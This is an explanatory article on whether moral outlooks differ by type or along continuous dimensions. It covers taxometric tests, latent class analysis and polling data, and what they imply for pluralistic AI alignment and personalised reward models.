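# Types or dimensions: how people's moral outlooks differ, and how AI alignment should model them

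## What types and dimensions are

A person's moral outlook is the overall pattern of values and moral judgements that shows in their answers, choices and ratings. Researchers describe differences in outlook in two main ways. Some sort people into a few types, such as traditionalists and progressives. Others place each person on one or more continuous scales, called dimensions, such as how much weight they put on loyalty. Psychologists have argued over the two approaches for decades, mostly in the study of personality and mental illness. The choice now also matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, because a system that serves people who disagree needs some model of how they disagree.

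Suppose a nurse thinks it is morally wrong for a patient to end his life with a doctor's help, and her brother thinks it is acceptable. Both views are common. *About 6 in 10 Americans don't have moral objections to medical aid* (Leppert, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 8,937 American adults from May 2025, in which 35% called the practice morally wrong, 34% called it morally acceptable, and 29% said it was not a moral issue. The nurse and her brother use the same AI assistant, which keeps a record of each of them so that its answers on other matters, such as a living will for their father, suit the person asking. What should each record contain?

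The developers can predict only a little from the siblings' answers to the one question. They could store a label for each sibling, "religious traditionalist" for her and "secular liberal" for him, and let the assistant infer their other views from what people with that label tend to think. Or they could store numbers for how much each sibling cares about, say, personal choice and the sanctity of life. A label is simple and supports many predictions at once, which works well if the people who share it really are alike. Numbers can describe a nurse who is strict about death and relaxed about everything else, but using them assumes that the same scales make sense for both siblings.

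An *indicator* is an observed answer or score, such as the nurse's "morally wrong", that researchers use as evidence of something they cannot observe directly. A *latent variable* is the unobserved difference between people that would explain their answers. If it is a category, it is a *type* (or taxon): a person is either in it or out of it, and its members differ from everyone else in kind. If it is a quantity, it is a *dimension*, and people differ on it by degree. Blood group is a type and height is a dimension. A type has a boundary whether or not anyone identifies it, but any line across a dimension, such as the height at which a person counts as tall, is a convention.

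Survey percentages alone rarely show whether people differ by type or along a dimension. Among the Americans who told Pew that religion is very important in their lives, 59% call doctor-assisted death wrong. The figure falls to 31% where religion is somewhat important, 14% where it is not too important and 8% where it is not important at all. These figures could reflect a dimension, with opposition rising with devotion. They could also come from two types, a strict one whose members call the practice wrong 90% of the time and a lenient one whose members do so 5% of the time. If the strict type made up 64%, 31%, 11% and 4% of the four religious groups, the percentages would match Pew's to the nearest point, although nobody would hold an intermediate outlook.

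### A test for telling them apart

*A conceptual and psychometric framework for distinguishing categories and dimensions* (De Boeck, Wilson and Acton, 2005) gives two criteria for deciding whether an observable category, such as a psychiatric diagnosis, an attitude group or a stage of child development, is type-like or dimension-like. Members of a type-like category are alike, after allowing for noise in their answers, while members of a dimension-like category still vary among themselves. Members of a type-like category also differ from outsiders in quality, rather than only in amount.

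An example with invented numbers illustrates the contrast between quality and amount. Suppose two groups judge two acts. The first is stopping treatment, at the patient's request, when the treatment keeps the patient alive and the patient is not otherwise dying. The second is giving a lethal drug to a patient who is dying. In the lenient group, 95% accept stopping treatment and 80% accept the drug. In the strict group, 76% accept stopping treatment and 40% accept the drug. Both groups find the drug harder to accept, and the gap between them is about 1.8 in log-odds for both acts, so the strict group is just lower on a shared scale. Suppose instead that one group judges by what the doctor does, and 90% accept stopping treatment while 20% accept the drug. The other group judges by whether the patient is dying anyway, and 20% accept stopping treatment while 90% accept the drug. Moving a group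 up or down a single scale cannot turn one of these patterns into the other.

In a simple response model, the log-odds that person p in group g accepts act i are θ(p) − b(i, g), where θ(p) is the person's leniency and b(i, g) is how hard the act is for that group to accept. In a dimension-like structure, θ varies within each group and b is the same for every group. In a type-like structure, θ is constant within each group and the pattern of b across acts differs between groups.

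One could object that the two patterns differ in quality only because the model has a single scale. If the model had one scale for how much the doctor's act matters to people and another for how much the patient's condition matters, the difference would again be one of amount, on two dimensions at once. This objection is fair, and it makes the other half of the test more important. If the types are real, people should cluster tightly at a few places in the larger space. If they spread out across it, the two groups were only the people at its extremes.

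Mixed results are possible too. Two tight bunches of people may sit at different points of one shared scale, or the members of a group may vary a good deal while ordering the acts differently from everyone else. De Boeck and his co-authors allow for such hybrids and treat being category-like as a matter of degree, which their framework sets out to measure. (A different kind of in-between case is mixed membership, in which each person belongs partly to several types.)

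The test also explains why an observed label reveals so little about whether people differ by type or by degree. Capital punishment is one of the attitudes to which De Boeck and colleagues applied their framework. People who say "I am against capital punishment" form a visible group, but they may all share a firm principle, or they may hold different positions on a scale of severity that a yes-or-no question has cut in two. Even the number of visible groups depends on the answers offered. Pew offered three labels for doctor-assisted death and found three groups of similar size. In Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, a poll from May 2026, Americans chose between "morally acceptable" and "morally wrong", and the Miami Herald reports the result for doctor-assisted suicide as 49% to 45%. The comparison is rough because the polls also differ in wording and date, but Gallup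 offered no label for the large group who don't consider the matter a moral one.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Disputes about whether there are "types of people" usually involve at least three questions:

- Do people form clumps, with many of them close together in some places and few in between?
- Do the same dimensions fit everyone, or do some people connect their views in a different way?
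- Is it useful to group people, even if there are no clumps?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. People could form two clumps at opposite ends of a scale that fits them all. They could also spread out smoothly in each of two countries, even if strictness about sex goes with strictness about money in only one of them. Grouping can be useful without clumps. Bodies vary continuously, for example, but small, medium and large are still useful clothes sizes.

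AI researchers risk concluding that people fall into distinct types because sorting them into types is useful. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of methods for reflecting differing values, warn that a group an algorithm infers from people's choices can predict new choices well without corresponding to any stable value or community. They want to see whether the group reappears when the data are resampled, carries over to new questions, and predicts choices better than a few prior answers would. Finer groups also contain fewer people, so a model may show differences between groups that in fact agree.

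### Two questionnaires

Much of the evidence on moral outlooks comes from two questionnaires. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the older of the two underlying theories. He defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) distinguishes ten values.

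| Basic value | What it aims at |
|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Achievement | Personal success by society's standards |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |
| Benevolence | The welfare of the people one is close to |
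| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms |
| Security | Safety and stability, for society and for oneself |

The values form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. Almost everyone cares about most of the ten to some extent, so people differ in how they rank them. In Schwartz's example, going to church may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but work against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. The European Social Survey uses a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. Each item is a short portrait of a person, and respondents rate how much that person is like them.

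Schwartz asked about broad goals rather than issues of the day because answers about current issues can shift with circumstances. An older four-item measure, by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, sorts people into materialists and postmaterialists by the goals they choose for their country. When researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people in each class changed substantially. The jobs version produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices version produced more when inflation was high. People's "type" depended on the wording and the state of the economy, though their values presumably hadn't changed.

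Moral foundations theory is narrower and covers only what people count as right and wrong. It began with five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The original questionnaire has 30 items in two parts. In one, respondents rate how relevant considerations are to their moral judgements, such as whether some people "were treated differently from others". In the other, they agree or disagree with statements, for example that people should not do disgusting things even if no one is harmed. In the United States, liberals score slightly higher on care and fairness, and conservatives tend to score higher on the other three. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, revised the questionnaire with data from 25 populations and split fairness into equality (equal shares) and proportionality (rewards according to merit). These are separate dimensions, so a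 person can want merit to count and also want less inequality.

Researchers who use either questionnaire normally give each person a score on every scale. This format is convenient and leaves open whether the scores cluster, but it assumes that the scales mean the same thing for everyone, which is doubtful for the original moral foundations questionnaire. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures* covers 30 societies (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and supports the five foundations, but finds that how closely the items track them varies by culture. Atari and colleagues cite a study of 27 societies that cast doubt on the five-part structure itself. On either account, the same raw score on loyalty may not mean the same thing in different cultures.

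### Pluralistic alignment and the reward model

*Pluralistic alignment* is the attempt to design AI systems that reflect differing human values rather than a single average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguished three forms of it, and most later work uses its terms.

*Overton pluralism* takes its name from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model lays out all the reasonable positions when asked about, for example, doctor-assisted death. Somebody has to decide which positions are reasonable, and a careless choice produces false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population and looking for clusters among the answers. These would be clusters of opinions on one question, and they can exist even if people do not fall into types.

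*Steerable pluralism* means that a model can answer faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a value, a school of thought or a group. The label for a perspective can be ambiguous. Catholic doctrine prohibits medical assistance in dying, yet 59% of the American Catholics in Leppert's figures see it as acceptable or as not a moral issue. A model asked for the Catholic view could therefore give the doctrine's single answer or the range of answers that Catholics hold.

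Under *distributional pluralism*, a model gives each answer as often as some population does. It would call the practice wrong about 35% of the time if matched to American adults, and 23% of the time if matched to Democrats and people who lean Democratic. This is a natural aim for simulating a survey, but less so for advising a patient. An overall match can also hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one whose members choose an option with probability 0.8 and one whose members choose it with probability 0.2, and a model that swaps the two probabilities. The model's overall figure of 50% is correct, but its figure for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

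Researchers disagree about where the nurse's assistant belongs in this scheme. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as steerable pluralism, with the individual user as the perspective. Wu and Bodhwani regard it as a related but separate problem, because predicting one user well does not show that a system represents the disagreements of a population. Both views raise much the same technical question, which is what the system uses to represent a person.

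In the usual method of training, nothing does. Developers show people pairs of responses, record which one they prefer, and fit a *reward model* that gives each response a score for how good it is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, starts from the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which every option has a positive strength and choices are a noisy reflection of those strengths. The chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives

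P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%.

The formula includes the responses but not the person choosing between them. Suppose that the nurse prefers a cautious answer about assisted death 90% of the time and her brother 10% of the time, and that the training data contain equally many people like each of them. The cautious answer wins half of its comparisons, so the two answers receive the same score, as if everybody were indifferent. If 70% of the data come from people like the nurse, the cautious answer wins 66% of the time and leads by about 0.66 points, and a system that always picks the higher-scoring answer will give the cautious one to the brother too. Sorensen and colleagues describe this as fitting the "average" preference and treating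 human variation as noise. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, go further and argue that this kind of training already acts as a voting rule, even when the developers never meant to choose one, notably the Borda count, in which an option earns points for every alternative that a voter ranks below it.

To serve both siblings, the score has to depend on who is asking. With types, the developers fit a separate reward function for each group and store which group the nurse belongs to. With dimensions, they fit one function that also takes a list of numbers about the user (a *user embedding*, learned from that person's choices), and they store the nurse's numbers. When the assistant infers something about her that goes beyond her own answers, it relies on the other members of her group in a typed system, but with an embedding it relies mostly on users whose numbers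 are close to hers, with no fixed cutoff for who counts as close.

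## Taxometric tests and what they find in personality

*Taxometric analysis* is a family of procedures that test whether a set of indicators reflects two latent groups or a continuum. Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist, began developing it in the 1960s to identify people with a schizotypal personality, which shows in odd beliefs, unusual perceptions and little pleasure in company. He thought that about one person in ten belonged to this type, and that these people were more likely than others to develop schizophrenia. No symptom was unique to the group, so he needed a way to infer its boundary from several imperfect signs. Meehl and his colleagues circulated the method in technical reports (Ruscio and Wang, 2022, *Taxometric Analysis*).

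A type also needs a cause that could produce a boundary. When many genes and experiences each push a trait up or down a little, their effects add up and people spread out smoothly, as they do in height. Ruscio and Wang list several ways a sharp division could arise. A single cause, such as a traumatic event, may be either present or absent. Influences may also build up with little effect until they pass a threshold, or two influences, such as a genetic predisposition and a stressful environment, may have an effect only when they occur together. In 1992, Meehl suggested that a gene with a large effect could create a personality type, and that an environment could mould people into one. For moral outlooks, the environment seems the more likely cause. A child in a strict religious community may learn rules about sex, food, prayer and dying all together, while a child elsewhere in the same town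 learns none of them.

### Covariance within slices

The procedure called MAXCOV, short for "maximum covariance", shows the reasoning most clearly. It needs three indicators. Suppose a questionnaire yields scores for how strongly a person objects to assisted death, to abortion and to experiments on embryos. Researchers then proceed as follows:

1. They sort everyone by one score, say the objection to assisted death.
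2. They cut the sorted list into slices, so that the people in a slice have nearly the same score.
3. Within each slice, they compute the covariance of the other two scores, which is positive when people who are high on one tend to be high on the other.
4. They plot the covariances from the lowest slice to the highest.

Now suppose that half the population belongs to a strict type and half to a lenient type. The types differ by 2 within-group standard deviations on every score, and within each type the scores are unrelated. A slice at the bottom contains almost only lenient people, and a slice at the top almost only strict people, so the covariance in both is close to zero. A slice in the middle contains both types. Its strict members score higher than its lenient members on both abortion and embryos, so the two scores covary.

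The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let p be the share of strict people in a slice, and set the lenient average at 0 and the strict average at 2. The average of the whole slice is then 2p on each of the remaining scores. Strict members are on average 2(1 − p) above it on both, and lenient members are 2p below it on both. Averaging the products of these deviations gives

covariance = p × 4(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × 4p² = p(1 − p) × 4.

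This is largest, at 1.0, when a slice is half and half, and falls towards 0 as one type fills the slice. For other gaps between the groups, the 4 becomes the product of the gaps on the two scores.

A continuum gives different results. The last column below describes an invented population without types, in which strictness follows a normal distribution and the three scores have the same variances and correlations as in the population with two types.

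| Score for assisted death | Strict share of the slice | Covariance with two types | Covariance with one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 12% | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.50 |

On the continuum, people in the same slice still differ somewhat in strictness, and by the same amount in every slice, so the curve is flat. Every pair of scores correlates at 0.5 in both populations, so a factor analysis of the correlations alone could not tell the populations apart, but comparing the slices can.

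A smaller type is harder to detect. If only 10% of people were strict, the half-and-half slice would move up to a score of about 2.1, and only 6% of the population would lie beyond it, or about 19 people in a sample of 300. The curve would rise towards the right-hand edge, but there might be too few people beyond the peak to show it falling again.

### Two other curves

Researchers usually run several procedures because Meehl wanted confidence to come from agreement between different methods, not from a significance test. MAXEIG is closely related to MAXCOV, but it uses overlapping slices and replaces the single covariance with an eigenvalue, a number that summarises how strongly all the remaining indicators vary together. The two give such similar results that running both provides no real check, so researchers usually pair one of them with MAMBAC and L-Mode.

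MAMBAC stands for "mean above minus below a cut" and needs only two indicators. Researchers sort people by one score, cut the list in two, and subtract the lower group's average on the other score from the upper group's. They repeat this at different cuts and plot the differences, which form a hill if there are two groups and a bowl if there is a continuum. With the strict and lenient types, a cut at the boundary separates them fairly well and gives a difference of 1.37. A cut far out at a score of 3 leaves many strict people on the lower side, and the difference falls to 1.07. In the matching population without types, the difference is 1.13 in the middle and 1.43 at the outer cut.

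In L-Mode, researchers run a factor analysis on all the indicators, estimate each person's score on the main factor, and plot the distribution of those scores. They don't cut the sample at any point. Two humps in the plot suggest two groups, while one suggests a continuum.

### Comparison data and the CCFI

For decades researchers judged these curves by eye, comparing them with textbook curves from normally distributed data. But real answers are seldom normally distributed. If most people object to very little and a few object strongly, the scores are skewed, and a continuum can then produce a curve that looks like evidence of a small type. Researchers could also choose which slices and plots to use, which made it easier for those who expected a type to find one.

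In 2007 John Ruscio and two colleagues replaced the textbook curves with curves made to fit the data at hand. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms*, which uses four surveys of German adolescents, follows what is now the standard routine. The researchers generate two artificial populations of 100,000 people each, one with two types and one with a continuum. Both copy the skew of the real answers and the correlations between them. The researchers draw 100 samples from each population, each as large as the real one, and run the same procedures on all of them. They can then measure how far the real curve lies from the typical curve for each structure, and combine the two distances in the *comparison curve fit index*, or CCFI:

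CCFI = distance from the dimensional curve / (distance from the dimensional curve + distance from the two-type curve).

If the real curve lies 0.02 from the dimensional curve and 0.06 from the two-type curve, the index is 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25. Values below 0.45 favour a dimension, values above 0.55 favour types, and researchers treat values in between as ambiguous. They usually average the index over several procedures.

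In *Dimensions over categories*, Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020) base their trust in the index on simulation studies. In one from 2010, Ruscio and three co-authors generated 100,000 datasets, half with types and half without. The average index fell outside the ambiguous band for 94.8% of the datasets, and it identified the structure correctly 99.4% of the time. That accuracy is impressive, but every dataset had one of the two structures that the index compares, so the result doesn't show how the index behaves in a population with, say, five loose groups. Ruscio also helped devise the index, although his software is public and others can repeat the work.

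### Personality types that disappeared

In 1979, Meehl and Robert Golden reported evidence for the type Meehl had proposed, and nine of the first ten taxometric studies of personality found a type. These types included self-monitoring (how much people adjust their behaviour to their audience), the hurried and competitive "Type A" personality, and psychopathy.

Nick Haslam, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne, reviewed this research in 2019 and found 102 articles with 194 findings, each a conclusion about one trait in one sample. Researchers concluded in favour of a type in 65.2% of the findings made without comparison data and 3.9% of those made with it. The average index in the findings with comparison data was 0.33.

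| Trait | Types found without comparison data | Types found with comparison data |
|---|---|---|
| Schizotypy | 29 of 33 | 1 of 9 |
| Anxiety sensitivity | 11 of 11 | 0 of 9 |
| Antisocial traits | 4 of 4 | 1 of 24 |
| All personality findings | 60 of 92 | 4 of 102 |

The two sets of studies covered different mixes of traits, which could explain part of the gap but not most of it, because the gap is just as striking within single traits. Haslam also took the older conclusions from the researchers themselves and the newer ones from the index. That difference is much of his point, since the older researchers were reading curves by eye.

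Later studies contradicted the evidence for several well-known personality types. Studies with comparison data overturned the 1985 finding that self-monitoring is a type and the 1989 finding that Type A is one. After a 1994 study described psychopaths as a distinct class, 23 of 24 findings on psychopathy with comparison data fitted a dimension better.

Four findings with comparison data did favour types. Two concerned male and female homosexuality, which few psychologists would call a personality trait. The other two concerned antisocial personality disorder and schizotypy, but most comparable studies of each did not favour types.

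Schizotypy, the trait taxometric methods were first developed to study, is the least settled case. Of 42 findings, 30 support a type, but Haslam gives most weight to the nine with comparison data, and only one of those does. He also points out that researchers who find a type disagree about what it is. Their estimates of its size range from under 5% of ordinary samples to over 30%, and one study found three partly overlapping types in the same students. A real category should produce more consistent results, although poor questionnaires could explain some of the inconsistency.

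### The wider record

Haslam and colleagues then did a meta-analysis covering mental disorders and other differences between people. It included 317 findings from 183 articles, all with comparison data. Of these findings, 240 favoured a dimension, 53 favoured types and 24 were ambiguous. The overall index was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42.

The evidence for types was not significantly stronger for disorders than for normal variation, with an index of 0.42 for disorders and 0.36 for normal variation. In none of the 17 subject areas did the evidence clearly favour types. The results for eating disorders, childhood disorders and substance use were inconclusive, with averages slightly above 0.5 and intervals that included 0.5.

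The team also looked for individual exceptions. To count, a candidate needed a finding in favour of types that a different research group had replicated, and most of its findings had to favour types. Six psychological candidates passed: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder (repeated outbursts of anger), problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and paedophilia. This was a low bar, since most of the six had only one replication and paedophilia passed by four findings to three.

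Apart from autism, these candidates involve particular behaviours or preferences. Haslam and colleagues speculate that such types develop through learning, as people who start a pattern are drawn further into it, and they connect this with Meehl's idea of environments that mould people. Gambling fits this description well, because someone who starts to chase losses has a new reason to gamble that an occasional player lacks, which may leave few people in between. There is little evidence for this mechanism, but it would also apply to some moral and religious commitments.

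### Where the tests are weak

The most familiar difficulty with taxometric tests is that they can miss small groups. Ruscio and Wang recommend a sample of at least 300 people, with at least 50 members of the suspected type making up at least 10% of it. The groups should differ by at least 1.25 standard deviations on each indicator, and indicators should correlate only weakly within each group. A study can fall short on one requirement if it does well on others. Still, an ordinary survey could easily miss a type that contained 2% of the population, and a critic could say that this is why so many studies have found dimensions rather than types.

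Haslam and colleagues give four replies:

- Researchers in the field know how large a sample they need.
- Samples have grown over the years, while results have moved towards dimensions.
- Larger samples gave slightly lower values of the index, though not significantly so, and the criticism predicts higher ones.
- For mental disorders, the index was almost the same in clinical samples (0.401) as in community samples (0.410), even though disorders are much more common among patients.

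The comparison with patients is the most convincing because it directly changes the size of the suspected group. However, it applies only to disorders, and there is no equivalent group of patients for unusual moral outlooks.

Researchers could deliberately recruit members of a rare group, but if they combine 200 members of a strict church with 200 members of a humanist society, the sample will contain two groups whether or not the population does. The same happens if they keep strong liberals and strong conservatives and drop everyone in between. In the meta-analysis, samples of this kind did not have significantly higher values of the index, although the difference was close to significant for those that dropped the middle. Studies of moral outlooks would be especially prone to this sampling problem because they often aim to compare opposed camps.

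Skewed answers are less of a problem than they used to be, because the comparison data have the same skew. A more serious limit is that the method compares two groups with a continuum, and a population may contain more than two groups. Suppose there were three equally common groups, spaced 2 standard deviations apart on every score. The MAXCOV curve would be 0.42, 0.85 and 0.42 at the centres of the three groups, and 1.07 at the two boundaries between them. A modest sample could easily blur this broad hump with its shallow dip. The shape matches neither the single peak of two types nor the flat line of a continuum, so the index is hard to predict.

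Types could also lie in a combination of traits. If two groups differed by 0.7 standard deviations on each of ten unrelated traits, the difference on any one trait would fall short of the recommended 1.25. Across all ten traits, the distance between the groups would be 0.7 × √10, or about 2.2 standard deviations, which is enough to assign most people to the right group. Most of the personality studies tested one trait at a time and would miss such groups. They are therefore weak evidence against types defined by whole profiles, such as the four personality types that researchers have reported from cluster analysis.

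Stamovlasis and Vaiopoulou (2025), in *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs*, tested both single traits and pooled traits in about 2,000 Greek secondary school students and 494 teachers. The results indicated dimensions when they analysed the items for one trait, such as students' confidence in their own ability, but were ambiguous when they combined all the items on students' goals or all those on teachers' readiness for a new way of teaching. These ambiguous results are not evidence of hidden types, because items that measure several different dimensions do not resemble either of the simple comparison populations. An ambiguous result may mean only that both models are wrong.

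### From personality to moral outlooks

Nobody seems to have published a taxometric study of moral foundations, Schwartz's basic values or political ideology. The data would allow one, because the questionnaires collect several graded answers from each person and the samples run to thousands. Pew's question about doctor-assisted death would not be enough by itself, because Ruscio and Wang ask for at least two indicators with four or more ordered levels each, and the question offers three labels in no clear order.

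The closest existing studies cover traits with some moral content, and they mostly point to dimensions. Denson, Iyer and Lickel (2010) found that explicit racial prejudice varies by degree, and Beller and Bosse (2017) found the same for Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for gain. A 2007 study found the same for sensitivity to disgust, which is clearly related to the purity foundation. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* reports the same result for a lack of guilt and empathy, which is close to the opposite of care. Together with the findings on psychopathy, these results make it unlikely that people divide into two kinds on care or purity.

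Religious fundamentalism is the exception. In the meta-analysis most findings on it favoured a type, but the supporting results all came from one article, Beller and Kröger's study of young people in Egypt and Saudi Arabia, so it was left off the list of candidates. Two samples from one team are weak evidence, and the result may not hold in countries where religion has a different place in public life. Still, of all the traits in the taxometric literature, fundamentalism perhaps most resembles a moral outlook as people live it, because it is a set of beliefs about how everyone should behave that people learn and hold together.

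How much weight the personality results deserve depends on what moral outlooks resemble. If a person's concern for loyalty is like a personality trait, with many small influences adding up, then the 3.9% from Haslam's review is a reasonable starting point, and anyone who claims to have found a "loyal type" needs strong evidence. If an outlook is more like an addiction or a religious commitment, the better comparison is the broader literature, where about one finding in six supports types. Scores on single foundations or values look more like traits, while membership of a demanding moral community looks more like a commitment, because the community rewards people for accepting its whole outlook and may exclude those who accept only part of it.

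The way people change could help separate these cases. Stamovlasis and Vaiopoulou argue that people should move smoothly along a dimension but jump between types. On this view, a person whose outlook is a matter of degree would become less strict about one issue after another, while a convert would change on many issues quickly. The contrast is imperfect because a dramatic event can also push someone far along a dimension. But a survey that followed the same people for years could show whether many of them pass through the middle or hardly anyone stays there.

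The personality results also leave open whether the same scales fit everyone. Taxometric procedures look for a gap between groups that differ on all the indicators at once. In the earlier example, the two groups judged by different features of a case, so each was stricter about one act and more lenient about the other. If researchers added up the answers into a single strictness score, both groups would have the same average, and a test based on those scores would find no gap. The personality results therefore give an AI developer fairly good grounds for recording as numbers how much the nurse and her brother each care about loyalty or purity, but much less reason to assume that those numbers combine in the same way when the two of them judge a case.

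## Why clustering methods find groups in continuous data

Taxometric tests compare a two-group model with a continuum, usually on one trait at a time, so they can miss a population with several groups or with groups that differ in their overall pattern of traits. Researchers can look for both with a *mixture model*, which describes a population as a weighted sum of groups, each with its own distribution of answers. They can fit any number of groups. Much of the research that divides people into moral or political types relies on mixture models, but these models also produce groups when the population has none.

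### The latent class model

Mixture models for categorical answers go by the name of *latent class analysis*, which *Sparse Latent Class Analysis For Dichotomous Responses* (2026) traces to work by Lazarsfeld and Henry in 1968 and Goodman in 1974. Researchers suppose that each person belongs to one of K classes, and that within a class the answers to different questions are unrelated. The probability that a person gives the answers x₁ to x_J is then

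P(x₁, …, x_J) = Σₖ πₖ × P(x₁ | k) × … × P(x_J | k),

where πₖ is the share of the population in class k, and P(x₁ | k) is the probability that a member of class k gives the answer x₁ to the first question. The sum runs over all K classes.

The table gives an invented example with two classes and three questions.

| Probability of answering "morally wrong" | Strict class (40% of people) | Lenient class (60% of people) |
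|---|---|---|
| Assisted death | 90% | 20% |
| Abortion | 80% | 10% |
| Experiments on embryos | 70% | 20% |

Suppose someone calls the first two wrong and accepts the third. A strict person gives this set of answers with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216, and a lenient person with probability 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.016. Multiplying these by the class shares gives 0.0864 and 0.0096. So 9.6% of the population should answer this way, and 0.0864 / 0.096, or 90%, of those people are strict. This last step uses Bayes' rule, which gives every respondent a probability of belonging to each class.

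The model assumes that answers are unrelated within a class, which is called *local independence*, so all the correlation between answers has to come from differences between the classes. If two questions are near-duplicates, people will tend to answer them the same way whatever class they are in, and the model can only account for this by adding a class.

When the indicators are continuous, the method is called *latent profile analysis*, and researchers usually model each score as normally distributed within each class. They also choose whether the spread of each score can differ between classes and whether scores can be correlated within a class. *Analysis of the 24-Hour Activity Cycle* (2023), a study of daily activity and cognitive function, lists the four possible combinations. Stricter combinations tend to require more classes to fit the same data, so the number of "types" depends partly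 on this technical choice.

### How the classes are estimated

Researchers start out knowing neither who belongs to which class nor what the classes are like, and they would need one to work out the other. The usual solution, the expectation–maximisation algorithm, alternates between the two:

1. Start with a rough guess at the class shares and answer probabilities.
2. Use Bayes' rule to compute each person's probability of belonging to each class.
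3. Recompute the shares and answer probabilities, counting each person towards each class in proportion to those probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose there are 1,000 respondents and their probabilities of being strict add up to 420. The new share of the strict class is then 42%. If 357 of that 420 comes from people who called abortion wrong, the new probability that a strict person calls it wrong is 357 / 420, or 85%.

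Each round fits the data at least as well as the one before. The process can still settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so researchers repeat it from many starting points. No step tests whether there are any classes. A researcher who asks for four classes will normally get four, with sizes, profiles and a probability of membership for every respondent.

### Choosing the number of classes

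More classes always allow a closer fit, so researchers need a reason to stop adding them. The most common guide is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = −2 ln L + p ln N,

where L is the probability of the data under the fitted model, p is the number of estimated parameters and N is the number of respondents. Lower values are better, so an extra class has to improve the fit by enough to pay for its parameters.

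Researchers can instead use a likelihood ratio test to check whether K classes fit significantly better than K − 1. The usual significance tables don't apply here, so researchers either use an adjusted test, such as the Vuong–Lo–Mendell–Rubin test, or simulate data with K − 1 classes to see how much an extra class improves the fit by chance.

Researchers also report *entropy*, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how certain the class assignments are. If there were two classes and each person had a 90% chance of being in one and a 10% chance of being in the other, entropy would be only 0.53.

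These guides often conflict. *The distribution of parent‐reported autistic and subclinical ADHD traits in children* gives results for a sample of children with and without an autism diagnosis. The table shows its models with equal variances across classes, and a model with two dimensions and no classes.

| Model | BIC | p-value against one class fewer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 class | 6,553 | – | – |
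| 2 classes | 5,916 | <0.001 | 0.97 |
| 3 classes | 5,761 | 0.034 | 0.95 |
| 4 classes | 5,699 | 0.320 | 0.92 |
| 5 classes | 5,684 | 0.390 | 0.91 |
| 6 classes | 5,673 | 0.260 | 0.91 |
| 2 dimensions | 5,591 | – | – |

Entropy is highest with two classes, the significance test supports three, and the BIC is lowest with six, where it is still falling when the table ends. A researcher who looked only at the class models could defend any of these numbers. But the model with two dimensions has a lower BIC than all of them, and it uses 21 parameters, compared with 54 for the six-class model. This result depends on the criterion, because the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which has a smaller penalty for extra parameters, is lower for the six-class model (5,513 against 5,529). Still, a researcher would have to fit the model with dimensions to learn that it is a serious alternative. The high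 entropy doesn't show that the classes are real either, since cutting a precisely measured continuum into pieces also leaves little doubt about which piece most people belong in.

The number of classes can differ between two halves of the same sample. In *Using the Multidimensional AIMES to Estimate Connection-to-Nature in an Australian Population*, the results supported two classes in one subsample and three in the other. In the first subsample, every additional class was significant on the simulation-based test, probably because the sample was large.

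Disagreement of this kind may mean the question has no good answer. *Exploring Sensory Subgroups in Typical Development and Autism Spectrum Development* cites an argument by Fushing and McAssey that asking for the "optimal" number of classes may be ill-posed unless the groups are well separated. Yet researchers often take the classes as evidence that categories exist, and this evidence is weak if the method would have found classes even without categories. *Categories or dimensions?*, a review of taxometric studies of autism, ADHD and language disorders, covers 14 articles, six of which also used clustering. In all six, researchers interpreted the clusters as support for categories, although in one of them the taxometric tests had favoured a dimension for ADHD.

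### The same correlations from classes and dimensions

In the MAXCOV example, the population with strict and lenient types had the same correlations as the population without types. To see why, suppose every questionnaire item has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that the covariance of two items equals their correlation. In the population with types, half the people average +0.6 on every item and half average −0.6, and the items are uncorrelated within each type. The covariance of any two items is then the average of 0.6 × 0.6 and (−0.6) × (−0.6), which is 0.36. In the population without types, people differ along a single dimension, and each item has a *loading* of 0.6, meaning that a person's score is 0.6 times their position on the dimension plus unrelated noise. Any two items then correlate at 0.6 × 0.6, which is also 0.36.

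In general, K − 1 dimensions can reproduce the correlations that K classes create. For example, the average profiles of three classes always lie on a plane, so two dimensions are enough.

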